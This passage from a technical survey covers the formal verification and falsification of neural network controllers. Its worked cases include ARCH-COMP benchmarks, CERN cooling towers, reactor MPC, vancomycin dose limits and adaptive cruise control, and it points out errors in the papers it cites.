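ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares tools for this task. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same server. Three of the tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach) model a controller that holds its action between readings. The table shows how long each took to produce a proof on seven of the cases.

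| Case | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
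| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | smaller start only | no proof | not listed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof | not listed | no proof |

Checking a cruise controller has become much faster. In 2019, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed an average of 305 seconds on a desktop computer to check a case with the same starting ranges and a network of the same size. But the guarantee covers only 5 seconds and a single scenario, in which the car ahead brakes with one fixed command.

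The two robot controllers are the same size, and both must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Their designers trained one in the usual way, on individual states, and the other on sets of states around each one. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 25 pieces for the set-trained controller and 640 for the other. An engineer who can choose how to train a controller may save more time by training it on sets than by using a better verification tool.

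CROWN-Reach took nearly an hour to verify the quadrotor and had to split the problem into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower in each of the six uncertain variables. In the cart-pole problem, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 steps, and each step can enlarge the enclosure. CORA verified the cart-pole after shrinking the starting ranges to 40 per cent of their width.

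No tool proved the docking case as specified. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear speed limit, which allows the spacecraft to fly faster when it is farther from its target. The margin is also thin at the nearest corner of the starting region, where the highest starting speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so the proof fails if an enclosure overestimates the speed by 1 cm/s. JuliaReach found a proof when its developers halved the starting velocities, which raises the margin there to about 0.2 m/s.

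The tools also found real violations. An aircraft model with twelve state variables broke its limits from one corner of the starting region, and all three tools showed this within 7 seconds. The double pendulum's "more robust" controller also failed, but its limits were tighter than the less robust controller's. The tools settled nearly the same cases as in 2025, and the main progress was in speed. JuliaReach cut the time for its double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

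### Controllers that act continuously

A controller that takes readings more often usually performs better, but it is harder to verify. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) measured this on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using camera images. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed which cells the aircraft can reach from each one. A cell counts as verified if no chain of these transitions leads off the runway.

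| Readings per second | Verified cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| continuous | 84% |

At 100 readings per second, the analysis becomes less accurate because it adds an error at every step, but the aircraft does not become more dangerous. The positions span at least 20 m, so each of the 128 cells across the runway is at least about 16 cm wide. If an enclosure overlaps a neighbouring cell by a millimetre, the whole cell counts as reachable. By a rough calculation, this can add 16 cm of spurious sideways movement per step. That is 0.16 m/s at one reading per second, but 16 m/s at 100, which is three times the aircraft's taxi speed.

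For the continuous case, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replace the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error range. A reachability tool can then treat the controller as part of the plant's differential equations. The tool rounds to whole cells only at the end of each analysis step, however often the controller acts. The aircraft may leave the cell during the step, so the formula must hold in a wider region. The program estimates this region from simulations, enlarges it, and checks that the computed motion stays inside. If it doesn't, the program enlarges the region further and checks again.

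The cells also provide a guarantee over unlimited time, because if the set of reachable cells stops changing from one step to the next, it will never change again. For starting positions within 9 m of the centre line and headings within 10 degrees, the set settled into a small area around the centre under continuous control, but it spread out as the fixed frequency increased.

The 84 per cent figure still depends on the error ranges, which come from comparing the formulas with the network's outputs. When ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to prove the ranges with two network verifiers, about 80 per cent of the cells remained undecided, even with a time limit of 12 hours. Most of the decided cells passed, but a few had errors about 5 per cent larger than assumed. Widening all the ranges by 10 per cent lowered the result only to 83 per cent, which is encouraging but not yet a proof. A second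 network also generates the camera images from the aircraft's position, so the result applies to a real camera only if that network covers everything the camera might see.

The fourth tool in the 2026 competition, immrax, supports only continuous control. It proved cruise control in 0.12 seconds and the robust robot controller in 33 seconds. It found a violation on the single pendulum, which does not reach its permitted range in time from one corner of the starting region. The other three tools proved the same controller safe when it holds each action for 0.05 seconds. A result for continuous control therefore does not carry over to a sampled controller, or vice versa. The competition report lists immrax's result for an attitude-control case as a violation in its table but as a proof in its text, so that result needs checking.

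### Searching for a violation

Falsification, the search for a counterexample, needs only a simulator, so it also works for plants and networks too large or complicated for reachability tools. Most falsification tools compute each run's robustness, its distance from a violation, which is negative if the run breaks the requirement.

The tank with a sensor error of up to 0.05 m shows how the measure guides the search. A run from 1.5 m with an inflow of 0.03 m³/s and no sensor error ends at 1.45 m, so its robustness is 0.45. A run from 1.2 m with the lowest inflow and a reading 0.05 m too high ends at 1.125 m, so its robustness is 0.125. A pass/fail result would not distinguish these two runs, but the second run's lower robustness leads the program to try still lower starting levels. From 1 m, it finds the violation already known from the network check, a run that ends at 0.985 m.

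*BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) combines two ways of choosing the next run. The program simulates 20 runs, takes the five with the lowest robustness and draws a box around them. Inside the box, it fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untried conditions and the uncertainty of each prediction, then simulates the conditions where robustness might be lowest. After 20 more runs, it draws a new box. If two boxes in a row bring no improvement, it moves to an unexplored region.

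The table compares BEACON with the two methods it combines, Bayesian optimisation (the statistical model alone) and an evolutionary search called CMA-ES. It gives each method's best violation rate, with the number of simulations in brackets.

| Case | BEACON | Bayesian optimisation | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley | 83.2% (500) | 81.2% (400) | 86.9% (4,788) |
| Automatic transmission | 76.5% (200) | 85.7% (500) | 83.7% (4,744) |
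| Levitating magnet | 87.5% (200) | 79.7% (100) | 91.9% (1,157) |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 89.9% (100) | 81.4% (500) | 53.9% (6,442) |
| Air-fuel ratio in an engine | 15.5% (500) | 15.6% (400) | 16.9% (14,363) |

Yancosek and Baheri conclude that BEACON comes close to CMA-ES with far fewer simulations. But they also list the simulations per violation, which are the reciprocals of the rates, so the rate appears to be the share of simulated runs that break the requirement. If so, CMA-ES used more simulations because it ran for longer, not because it needed thousands to find its first violation. Four of the five systems also fail so often that finding one violation is easy. With 100 runs, BEACON's rate for the car was 75 per cent, so on average the first violation came after at most 25 runs. An engineer with a nearly safe controller needs to know how well the method finds rare violations,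 and these cases provide little evidence about that. Of the five systems, the car and the magnet have neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers a separate branch of the competition for falsification programs.

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, and it is weak evidence if violations are rare. If one starting condition in a million leads to a violation, 500 random runs have a 99.95 per cent chance of finding none. A guided search does better only if robustness falls gradually as conditions approach those that cause a violation. Yancosek and Baheri acknowledge that BEACON assumes this kind of smoothness and becomes less effective as the number of uncertain quantities grows.

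Even so, it usually makes sense to try falsification first, because it is quick and a violation makes attempting a proof pointless. For most benchmarks, CORA's developers simulate random runs and attempt a proof for the whole starting set only if no run fails. Corners of the starting region are good points to test, since both the aircraft model and the double pendulum failed there. JuliaReach found the pendulum's violation in 0.4 seconds, while its proof for the other pendulum controller took 14 minutes.

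A simulated violation also needs confirmation, because numerical errors can make a run appear to cross the limit slightly when it doesn't. CORA and JuliaReach therefore repeat the failing run as a reachability calculation from its single starting state. Starting from one state usually keeps the enclosure narrow, and if the whole enclosure lies outside the bound at some moment, the plant model certainly violates the bound.

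## Process control and drug dosing: three cases

### Cooling towers at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, needs large amounts of cooling water, and cooling towers release the heat into the atmosphere. In ventilation mode, nozzles spray the hot water and a fan draws air through it. In showering mode, the fan is off and natural draught cools the water. In bypass mode, the water skips the tower. Several towers share one basin, from which the water returns to the equipment.

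The controller chooses the mode and the fan speed, and must keep the outlet water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. Model predictive control (MPC) suits this task, but programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the rugged computers that run most process plants, have too little memory and computing power for it. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues therefore examine a network that imitates the MPC program. It reads three temperatures and has four hidden layers of eight neurons each. They call it a preliminary version and do not intend to deploy it.

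They checked six properties:

1. Each of the three modes occurs for some input.
2. Some input produces a fan speed in each of four ranges between 0 and 100 per cent.
3. In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60 to 100 per cent.
4. If the tower is in ventilation mode and all temperatures rise, it stays in that mode.
5. The layer that scores the modes never outputs a negative number, which would indicate a numerical overflow.
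6. A slight change in the inputs does not change the mode.

They compared three tools. PLCverif translates a PLC program and passes it to a software verifier, here CBMC. Z3 is a general SMT solver, and nnenum is a neural network verifier. The times for the first two properties are averages over several queries.

| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Modes occur | 4,932 s | 454 s | under 1 s | inputs found |
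| 2. Fan speeds occur | 6,162 s | 1,741 s | under 1 s | inputs found |
| 3. Fan range in ventilation | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | could not check | violated |
| 4. Stays in ventilation | 144 s | 727 s | under 1 s | violated |
| 5. No negative scores | 11 s | could not check | could not check | no violation |
| 6. Same mode after a slight change | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | could not check | violated |

PLCverif was the slowest on most properties, but it was the only tool that could express all six, and it checks the program that the PLC would run. For nnenum, the researchers had to translate the network by hand, remove its final softmax layer and split it in two, because nnenum accepts only one output. As a result, nnenum could not check property 3, which involves both the mode and the fan speed.

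The violation of property 3 is a real fault. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues entered the three temperatures from a counterexample into Siemens' PLC simulator, and the network again chose ventilation with a fan speed outside the range. The other results need more care, because the printed assertions contain several slips. The assertion for property 3 lacks a "not", so almost any normal input would violate it. Its units and mode numbers also differ from those in other assertions. Fan speed is a fraction here but a percentage in the assertion for property 2, and ventilation is mode 0 here but mode 2 in the assertion for property 4. The assertion for property 6 compares the modes in two successive cycles without limiting how much the temperatures change between cycles. It therefore contradicts property 1 as printed, because a network that can select every mode can also switch modes.

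The assertion for property 5 passed, but it would hold even if the softmax formula overflowed. In standard floating-point arithmetic, such an overflow produces infinity, zero or "not a number", none of which is negative.

The simplest method, testing every combination of inputs, worked best overall. The study limits each temperature to a range and to steps of a tenth of a degree, which leaves 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations. A Python program tested all of them against all the properties in 288 seconds. For readings in tenths of a degree, this is as conclusive as a proof, provided that the Python version computes the same outputs as the PLC. The method would soon become impractical with more sensors, since a fourth with 100 possible readings would raise the time to eight hours.

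### The missing temperature requirement

All six properties concern the mode and the fan speed, and none limits the water temperature over the next interval. Property 4 comes closest, since it requires ventilation when all three temperatures exceed fixed values. But a network could satisfy it and still run the fan at 60 per cent when only full speed cools the water enough. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave properties of the whole control loop to future work.

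With invented numbers and a reading every minute, the missing requirement could look like this in contract form:

> **Assumption.** The basin starts between 20 and 25 °C. Hot water arrives at 26 to 32 °C, and a tower at full fan speed cools it to between 17 and 23 °C. The inflow replaces at most a tenth of the basin's water per minute. Every reading is within 0.1 °C of the true temperature. **Guarantee.** The basin stays between 20 and 25 °C at all times.

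A short calculation converts the 20 °C and 25 °C bounds on the basin temperature into a property of the network. In bypass mode, water of up to 32 °C enters the basin, so a basin at temperature $y$ can reach $32 - (32-y)\,e^{-0.1}$ within a minute, which is at most 25 °C only if $y$ is at most 24.26 °C. At full fan speed, the incoming water may be as cold as 17 °C, and the basin stays at or above 20 °C only if $y$ is at least 20.32 °C. After allowing for sensor error, the network must choose full fan speed for readings of 24.2 °C or more and bypass for readings of 20.4 °C or less. Between these readings, any choice is safe for the next minute.

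This property again concerns only the mode and the fan speed, so PLCverif or an exhaustive test could check it. Unlike the six original properties, it comes from a plant model and a temperature limit. The check has to cover readings from 19.9 to 25.1 °C, because the sensor may be slightly wrong at either end.

### What the safety standard covers

Process plants usually protect critical limits with a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe state if the ordinary controller fails. When Fink and colleagues reviewed IEC 61511 in 2025, it did not cover neural networks for these systems, so anyone using one there would have to justify it without guidance from the standard. If a network only runs the fans, a conventional shutdown system can still protect the temperature limit.

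The specification workflow draws on ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. All three recommend formal verification for high-risk systems.

Fink and colleagues write that CERN's later work includes a continuing study of the robustness of a network that aligns crystal collimators in the accelerator, and first steps towards verifying another that estimates parameters of radiation monitors. They consider barrier functions attractive for continuous tasks such as temperature regulation because these functions can give guarantees without a time limit. However, they add that constructing valid ones for large nonlinear networks is still a research problem.

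### Treating the network's error as a disturbance

The tower's MPC program already contains temperature limits as constraints. The method that Alsmeier and colleagues applied to the simulated reactor in the first section can transfer such limits to a network.

In the reactor, substances A and B form C, which then breaks down into D. Every 30 seconds, the controller sets the concentration of A in the feed to between 1.00 and 1.50 mol/L. The network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons. If the earlier premises hold, its error is at most 0.05 mol/L.

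The next step is to calculate how such an error affects the plant. If the MPC program would choose $u$ and the network's action differs from it by $e$, the next state is

$$f(x, u+e) = f(x,u) + w, \qquad \|w\| \le L_u\,\|e\|,$$

where $L_u$ limits how strongly the feed affects the next state. For the reactor, $L_u$ is 0.05, so an error of 0.05 mol/L in the feed shifts the state by at most 0.0025 mol/L. Alsmeier and colleagues allow a further 0.001 for other disturbances, which gives 0.0035 in total. The MPC program can treat this like any other disturbance.

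To tolerate it, the program plans with narrower limits than the real ones. A deviation can grow by a factor of up to 1.11 per step, so after $n$ steps the real state may differ from the predicted one by

$$r_n = 0.0035\,\big(1 + 1.11 + \dots + 1.11^{\,n-1}\big) = 0.0035\;\frac{1.11^n-1}{0.11}.$$

The program therefore keeps its prediction for step $n$ at least $r_n$ inside the limits of 0.05 and 0.45 mol/L.

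| Step of the plan | Allowance (mol/L) | Limits for the prediction (mol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0535 to 0.4465 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.072 to 0.428 |
| 9 | 0.050 | 0.100 to 0.400 |

The program also limits planned feed concentrations to 1.05 to 1.45 mol/L, so that a network error of 0.05 cannot push the feed outside its allowed range.

These allowances ensure that the program can always find a new plan. Suppose it has a valid plan now, and 30 seconds later the reactor is off the predicted state by up to 0.0035 mol/L. If the program keeps the rest of the old plan, the prediction for what was step $n+1$ and is now step $n$ shifts by at most $0.0035 \times 1.11^n$. The allowance for that step falls by exactly this amount, from $r_{n+1}$ to $r_n$, so the old plan still satisfies the limits. For the final step, the plan must end in a region around the target state where a simple backup controller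 can take over, and the error must be small enough not to push the plan out of that region. By induction, a reactor that starts with a valid plan always has one, so its concentrations stay within the limits at every reading.

### What the certificate costs

Planning further ahead makes the controller more cautious. The reactor's controller plans ten steps. With a 20-step plan, the allowance for the last narrowed limits would be 0.199 mol/L, leaving a permitted band only about 0.001 mol/L wide. The drone's controller in the same study plans 30 steps, and its allowance removes about 31 per cent of the altitude range and 37 per cent of the velocity range.

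In the 100 simulated runs, the network's action was never more than 0.00086 mol/L from the MPC action, 58 times less than the permitted 0.05. But a designer who wants to rely on a smaller error must prove it, which takes more data. Reducing the permitted error from 0.05 to 0.03 would halve the distance that each training point can cover. With four state variables, this would increase the number of points sixteenfold, from 6.4 million to more than 100 million.

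The guarantee also covers only part of the permitted region. Alsmeier and colleagues placed 194,481 grid points across the permitted concentrations, and the program found a plan for 60,626 of them. At the remaining points, about 69 per cent of the total, the reactor is within its limits but the guarantee does not apply.

The theorem applies only at the times of the readings. A rough calculation from the reactor's rate equations suggests that a concentration can go only slightly outside the range between two consecutive readings, by at most about 0.003 mol/L. Tightening each limit by that amount would extend the guarantee to the time between readings.

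Alsmeier and colleagues state that the guarantee holds "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. The error bound does not apply at states where the MPC rule has a kink or a jump because a constraint starts or stops affecting the plan. The theorem assumes that these states together have zero volume and that continuous random noise affects the plant, so the probability of landing exactly on one is zero.

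The method could not work unchanged for CERN's tower because it requires a network whose output changes gradually, and the tower's network switches between modes. Near a switching point, a tiny difference in temperature can make the network select bypass where the MPC program selects ventilation, and no small error bound covers that mismatch. An engineer would have to design the MPC program so that either mode is safe near each switching point, as in the middle range of the basin example.

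### Deriving a dose limit for vancomycin

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little may leave the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) presents a dosing network and a proof that it never raises the modelled drug level above a limit $C_{safe}$, however many doses it gives.

Their model treats the body as a single volume $V$. A swallowed dose $D$ enters the blood at a rate set by the absorption constant $k_a$ and leaves it at a rate set by the elimination constant $k_e$. At time $t$ after the dose, it contributes

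$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

to the level in the blood. The contribution rises from zero, reaches a peak and then declines. The total level is the sum over all doses.

Let $c$ be the level when the network chooses the next dose $f(c)$. If every earlier dose is past its peak, the earlier doses together contribute at most $c$ from now on. The total therefore stays within the limit if

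$$c + C(f(c), t) \;\le\; C_{safe} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

This condition still contains the time, which a network verifier cannot handle. But it is enough to check the peak, where the derivative of $C$ is zero:

$$k_a e^{-k_a t} = k_e e^{-k_e t} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t^* = \frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a-k_e}.$$

Substituting the first equation into the formula for $C$ cancels most of it and leaves a peak of $\frac{D}{V}\,e^{-k_e t^*}$. The dose limit is therefore

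$$f(c) \;\le\; V\,(C_{safe} - c)\,e^{\,k_e t^*}.$$

For an invented patient with $k_a = 1$ per hour, $k_e = 0.1$ per hour, a volume of 50 L, a limit of 20 mg/L and a current level of 8 mg/L, the peak comes after 2.56 hours and the dose limit is about 775 mg. The true peak after this dose would be only about 18.3 mg/L, because the existing 8 mg/L declines while the body absorbs the new dose.

The interval between doses must be at least $t^*$. Suppose the same patient starts with no drug in the blood and the controller acts every hour. The condition first allows a dose of 1,292 mg. An hour later the level is 15.4 mg/L and the condition allows another 296 mg, although the body is still absorbing the first dose. After two and a half hours the level is about 24 mg/L. At the 12-hour intervals in *Vancomycert*, the drug level from every earlier dose is well past its peak.

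The full proof is by induction over the doses. By the induction hypothesis, the level stays within the limit up to the next dose. After that dose, the contributions from all earlier doses are declining, and the dose limit bounds the contribution from the new one. The condition includes the peak, so the proof holds between doses as well as at the dosing times.

### From the formula to a verified network

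Vehicle, the specification language used for the crosswind car, cannot compute exponentials. Sirman and colleagues therefore supply upper and lower approximations for $e^{-k_e t^*}$ and $e^{-k_a t^*}$, which the theorem prover Rocq has to check. To overestimate the peak safely, the specification must choose between the upper and lower approximations in each place, depending on whether $k_e$ or $k_a$ is larger.

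Both factors in the formula for $C$ are negative if $k_a < k_e$ and positive if $k_e < k_a$, because in the latter case $k_a - k_e$ is positive and the term with $k_e$ decays more slowly. The paper's explanation reverses the two cases, but the specification in the appendix chooses the approximations correctly, so the mistake does not affect the verified property. The shorter formula for the peak would avoid the problem, because it needs only an upper approximation of $e^{-k_e t^*}$ in both cases.

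The network has five inputs (drug level, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Its training data came from 50 simulated patients who were treated according to a simple rule every 12 hours for 24 days. Once the patient's constants are filled in, the dose limit is linear in the drug level and the dose, so the verifier Marabou can check it. The check covers every combination of the other four inputs within their ranges.

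Marabou does not handle strict inequalities properly, so Sirman and colleagues split the property in two. When the drug concentration is up to 99 per cent of the limit, the dose must respect the formula. From 99 to 100 per cent, the dose must be below a tiny value that they count as zero. For the invented patient, this second range starts at 19.8 mg/L, where the formula would still allow 13 mg. Sirman and colleagues built the network to show that a network can satisfy the specification. They did not evaluate how well it treats patients or report running times.

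The continuous medical device of Daggitt and colleagues (2026) is essentially the same case. Its vancomycin controller has the same five inputs and layer sizes, and the proof uses the same induction. They report that Marabou proved the property for their network, which they trained with a penalty for violating the specification. *Vancomycert* does not cover this kind of training. Their Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines, and they believe it is the first in a general-purpose theorem prover to show that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

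The Rocq proof holds for any positive constants with $k_a \ne k_e$, provided the dosing interval is long enough. For a new patient, an engineer therefore keeps the proof and reruns the network check with that patient's constants. The engineer must enter the constants correctly. The file that Daggitt and colleagues generated for Rocq uses $k_a = 4.5$ and $k_e = 3.5$, but the command printed in their paper swaps the two values. For a patient who matches the file, the swapped values would permit doses 29 per cent too large. Rocq would reject the approximations if someone swapped only the constants, but it could not detect a consistent set of values for the wrong patient.

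### How far the model is from a patient

The model assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin through a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. If the invented patient's 775 mg entered the blood at once, the level would jump from 8 to 23.5 mg/L. The correct dose limit for an immediate injection is 600 mg. Sirman and colleagues say that their method applies to any oral drug, and it would suit one that the gut absorbs well.

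The constants are also uncertain, though the theorem treats them as known and fixed. If the invented patient's volume is 40 L instead of 50, the dose limit falls from 775 to 620 mg. If the kidneys remove the drug half as fast, it falls to about 702 mg. Elimination could slow during treatment, because the drug can damage the kidneys, which is what the limit is meant to prevent. An engineer could allow for both changes by running the check with the smallest plausible volume and elimination rate. Measurement error also lowers the limit. If the true level may be 0.5 mg/L above the reading, the limit at a reading of 8 mg/L is 743 mg.

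In this model, elimination is proportional to the drug level, so the sum over the doses is exact and provides no hidden margin. Both papers wrongly describe the sum as an overestimate because the body eliminates more of the drug when the total level is higher.

The formal theorem also leaves out any drug already in the blood when treatment starts. The first dose depends on that starting level, but the theorem's total includes only the controller's own doses. Adding the starting level as one more declining term repairs the argument, as long as the patient is not still absorbing an earlier dose.

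The network property covers only white blood cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre and temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C. Healthy adults commonly have counts between about 4 and 11 thousand, so the count of a patient who recovers may fall below the verified range. The software could replace any out-of-range reading with the nearest verified value before passing it to the network. The guarantee would then still hold, because the dose limit does not depend on these inputs.

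### Adding a lower bound

A controller that never gives a dose satisfies the upper bound. The first formal definition in *Vancomycert* is even weaker, because it requires only that some safe list of doses exist, and the empty list is safe. The main theorem corrects this by referring to the doses the network outputs, but a network whose doses are all close to zero still satisfies it.

Preventing undertreatment requires a lower bound. Suppose the doctors want the invented patient's level to be at least 10 mg/L before each dose after the first. With 12-hour intervals this is impossible. When the level is 10 mg/L, the dose limit allows 646 mg, and 12 hours later the level is only 7.3 mg/L. Even a dose that took the true peak to exactly 20 mg/L would leave about 8.2 mg/L, so the doctors would have to change the interval or one of the bounds.

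With 8-hour intervals, both bounds are achievable. The level 8 hours after a dose of $D$ milligrams is about $0.449\,c + 0.00998\,D$, so it reaches 10 mg/L if $D$ is large enough. Together with the dose limit, this gives

$$1002 - 45\,c \;\le\; D \;\le\; 1292 - 64.6\,c.$$

At 10 mg/L, for example, the dose must be between 552 and 646 mg, so a network that never doses would fail immediately. A suitable dose exists for every level from 0 to 14.8 mg/L, and any such dose leaves the level between 10 and 12.9 mg/L at the next dosing time, so the condition can hold forever. Both limits are linear in the level and the dose, so Marabou could check the lower one in the same way as the upper one.

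## Collision avoidance: cars and aircraft

When the bounded variable is the distance to another vehicle, it depends partly on what that vehicle's driver or pilot does. Tyres limit how hard a driver can brake, and an airframe limits how sharply a pilot can turn, but designers often assume much milder behaviour than these limits allow. Which behaviour they assume can change the required distance more than any improvement to the controller.

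### The contract for following a car

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed unless it comes too close to the car ahead. The linear two-car contract let the follower brake as hard as it liked. A contract that a real car can meet has to limit both cars' brakes. With illustrative numbers:

Assume that the lead car never reverses and never brakes harder than 10 m/s², that the follower can always brake at 5 m/s² or more, and that the controller takes a reading at least every 0.1 seconds. Assume also that at the first reading, the gap is positive and exceeds the difference between the two cars' stopping distances. Under these assumptions, the guarantee is that the cars never touch.

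The lead car also travels some distance before it stops, and this distance counts in the follower's favour. If the lead car drives at $v_L$ and brakes at no more than $B$, the braking condition becomes

$$\text{gap} + \frac{v_L^2}{2B} \;>\; vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the follower's speed, $a$ its acceleration in the coming interval and $b$ the braking it can rely on. As before, the formula assumes that the follower is still moving at the end of the interval.

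In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove that a condition of this form keeps the cars apart for unlimited time. In their model, the lead driver may change acceleration at any moment, the follower's braking may vary above its guaranteed minimum, and the readings may come at irregular times. A separate theorem covers a car approaching from behind, which the controlled car must be able to outrun.

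The proof also assumes that $B$ is at least $b$. Otherwise, comparing stopping points is not enough, because the cars can collide while both are still moving. Suppose the follower drives at 30 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², while the lead car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². Their stopping distances differ by 23.3 m, but the gap shrinks by 25 m before their speeds match.

### Three assumptions about the lead driver

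Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the follower can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller keeps the speed constant for one more interval of 0.1 seconds. The required gap then depends only on what we assume the lead driver may do. The last column gives the difference in speed at impact if the lead car breaks that assumption and the follower brakes fully from the next reading.

| Assumption about the lead car | Required gap | If the assumption fails |
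|---|---|---|
| Any braking the tyres allow, up to 10 m/s² | 22.0 m | it hits a lorry and stops dead: impact at 14.1 m/s |
| An agreed rule: at most 6 m/s² | 8.7 m | it brakes at 10 m/s²: impact at 9.3 m/s |
| Cooperation: never harder than the follower can brake | 2.0 m | it brakes at 10 m/s²: impact at 4.5 m/s |

The cooperative cars would have to exchange their braking limits by radio, but they could then adapt to changing conditions. If rain reduces the follower's braking to 3 m/s², the lead driver limits braking to the same value, and a 2 m gap is still enough. Under the fixed rule, the required gap grows from 8.7 to 35.3 m.

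The impact in the last row is the mildest because the cars are so close that they collide before their speeds differ much. A follower 22 m behind would not hit the braking car, so the milder impact does not justify driving 2 m apart.

### From safe controllers to a network property

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, make a still more favourable assumption in their cruise-control example: the lead car keeps a constant speed. Only the relative motion then matters. Let $p$ be the gap, $v$ its rate of change (negative when the cars get closer) and $a$ the relative acceleration, which is positive when the follower brakes. With maximum braking $B$, now the follower's, the invariant set is

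$$p > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p \ge \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s behind another at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². If the lead car holds its speed, the follower needs a gap of at least 10 m to avoid a collision. If the lead car may brake at 10 m/s², the follower needs at least 70 m.

VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues present, turns a proof about many possible controllers into a property of one network:

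1. An engineer writes a control envelope and proves in differential dynamic logic that every controller within it keeps the cars apart.
2. A technique called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that contains only the current state and the chosen action. The formula is true exactly when the envelope permits that action.
3. The network property is that, for every state in the invariant set, the network's action makes this formula true.
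4. A network verifier checks the property. If it holds, a theorem transfers the envelope's guarantee to the car with the network.

For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking. It permits another acceleration $a$ if

$$p + vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} > \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}$$

and at least one of these holds: $v + aT < 0$, $v > 0$, or $v^2 < 2ap$. The first inequality ensures that the follower can still stop closing in after the next reading. The other conditions protect the time between readings. If the cars stop approaching each other partway through the interval, the gap is smallest at that moment, when it equals $p - v^2/(2a)$, and this value must be positive.

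The printed plant equation gives the acceleration the opposite sign, which does not fit these conditions. Teuber and colleagues use the sign shown here in the property they check for the network.

### Checking a nonlinear property

In 2024, the common network verifiers accepted only linear conditions, so they could not directly handle the squares in these formulas. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool called N³V around one such verifier, nnenum. N³V encloses each curved condition between straight lines and splits the property into linear queries. Some counterexamples to those queries are false alarms caused by the straight lines, so the tool checks them against the original formula.

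It can do this efficiently because a ReLU network is linear on each region where the same neurons are active. Around each counterexample, the tool replaces the network with a single linear function and uses an SMT solver to check whether the original condition fails anywhere in that region. This check involves only the controller's few inputs, not its hundreds of neurons. The method is complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, and it can list every region that contains a violation. The common query format has since gained nonlinear operations, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools in the 2026 competition could handle most benchmarks written in the new version.

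The larger cruise-control network in the 2024 study has four layers of 64 neurons. The check covers gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200, with an interval of 0.1 and maximum braking of 100. In metres and seconds, that braking would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so these values do not describe a real car.

N³V found this network unsafe in 87 to 300 seconds, depending on how closely the straight lines followed the curves. About 3 per cent of the inputs led to unsafe actions. In one simulated crash, the mistake came at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of 25. The car could still have avoided the collision then, because full braking needed a gap of only 3.1. But after one more interval at constant speed, the gap would be 2.5, which is too short.

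Teuber and colleagues then used the list of violations to help repair the network, training it further with about 13 per cent of the runs starting in the unsafe regions. They repeated this once. The new network passed verification in 70 to 277 seconds, except for gaps below 0.08 at low relative speeds. For those cases, they propose an emergency-braking backup.

They also tried four closed-loop tools from 2022 on 0.009 per cent of the same region. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR reached no verdict. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) reports much better results on this problem with ReachECO, a closed-loop reachability program. ReachECO repairs a controller and computes reachable sets until they stop changing, which proves safety for unlimited time. It succeeded in all its runs with five learned controllers,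 from starting boxes that cover about 96 per cent of the safe region in which the cars are approaching each other. Both results assume that the lead car has a constant speed, so neither covers a lead driver who brakes.

### When the lead driver may brake

Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a published highway case study in which the lead driver may brake at any time. The network chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. Its inputs can describe up to five cars, but the proof covers only the controlled car and one other. For the rest, the researchers assume that each car is slower than the next one ahead, so that traffic further ahead does not force the lead driver to brake.

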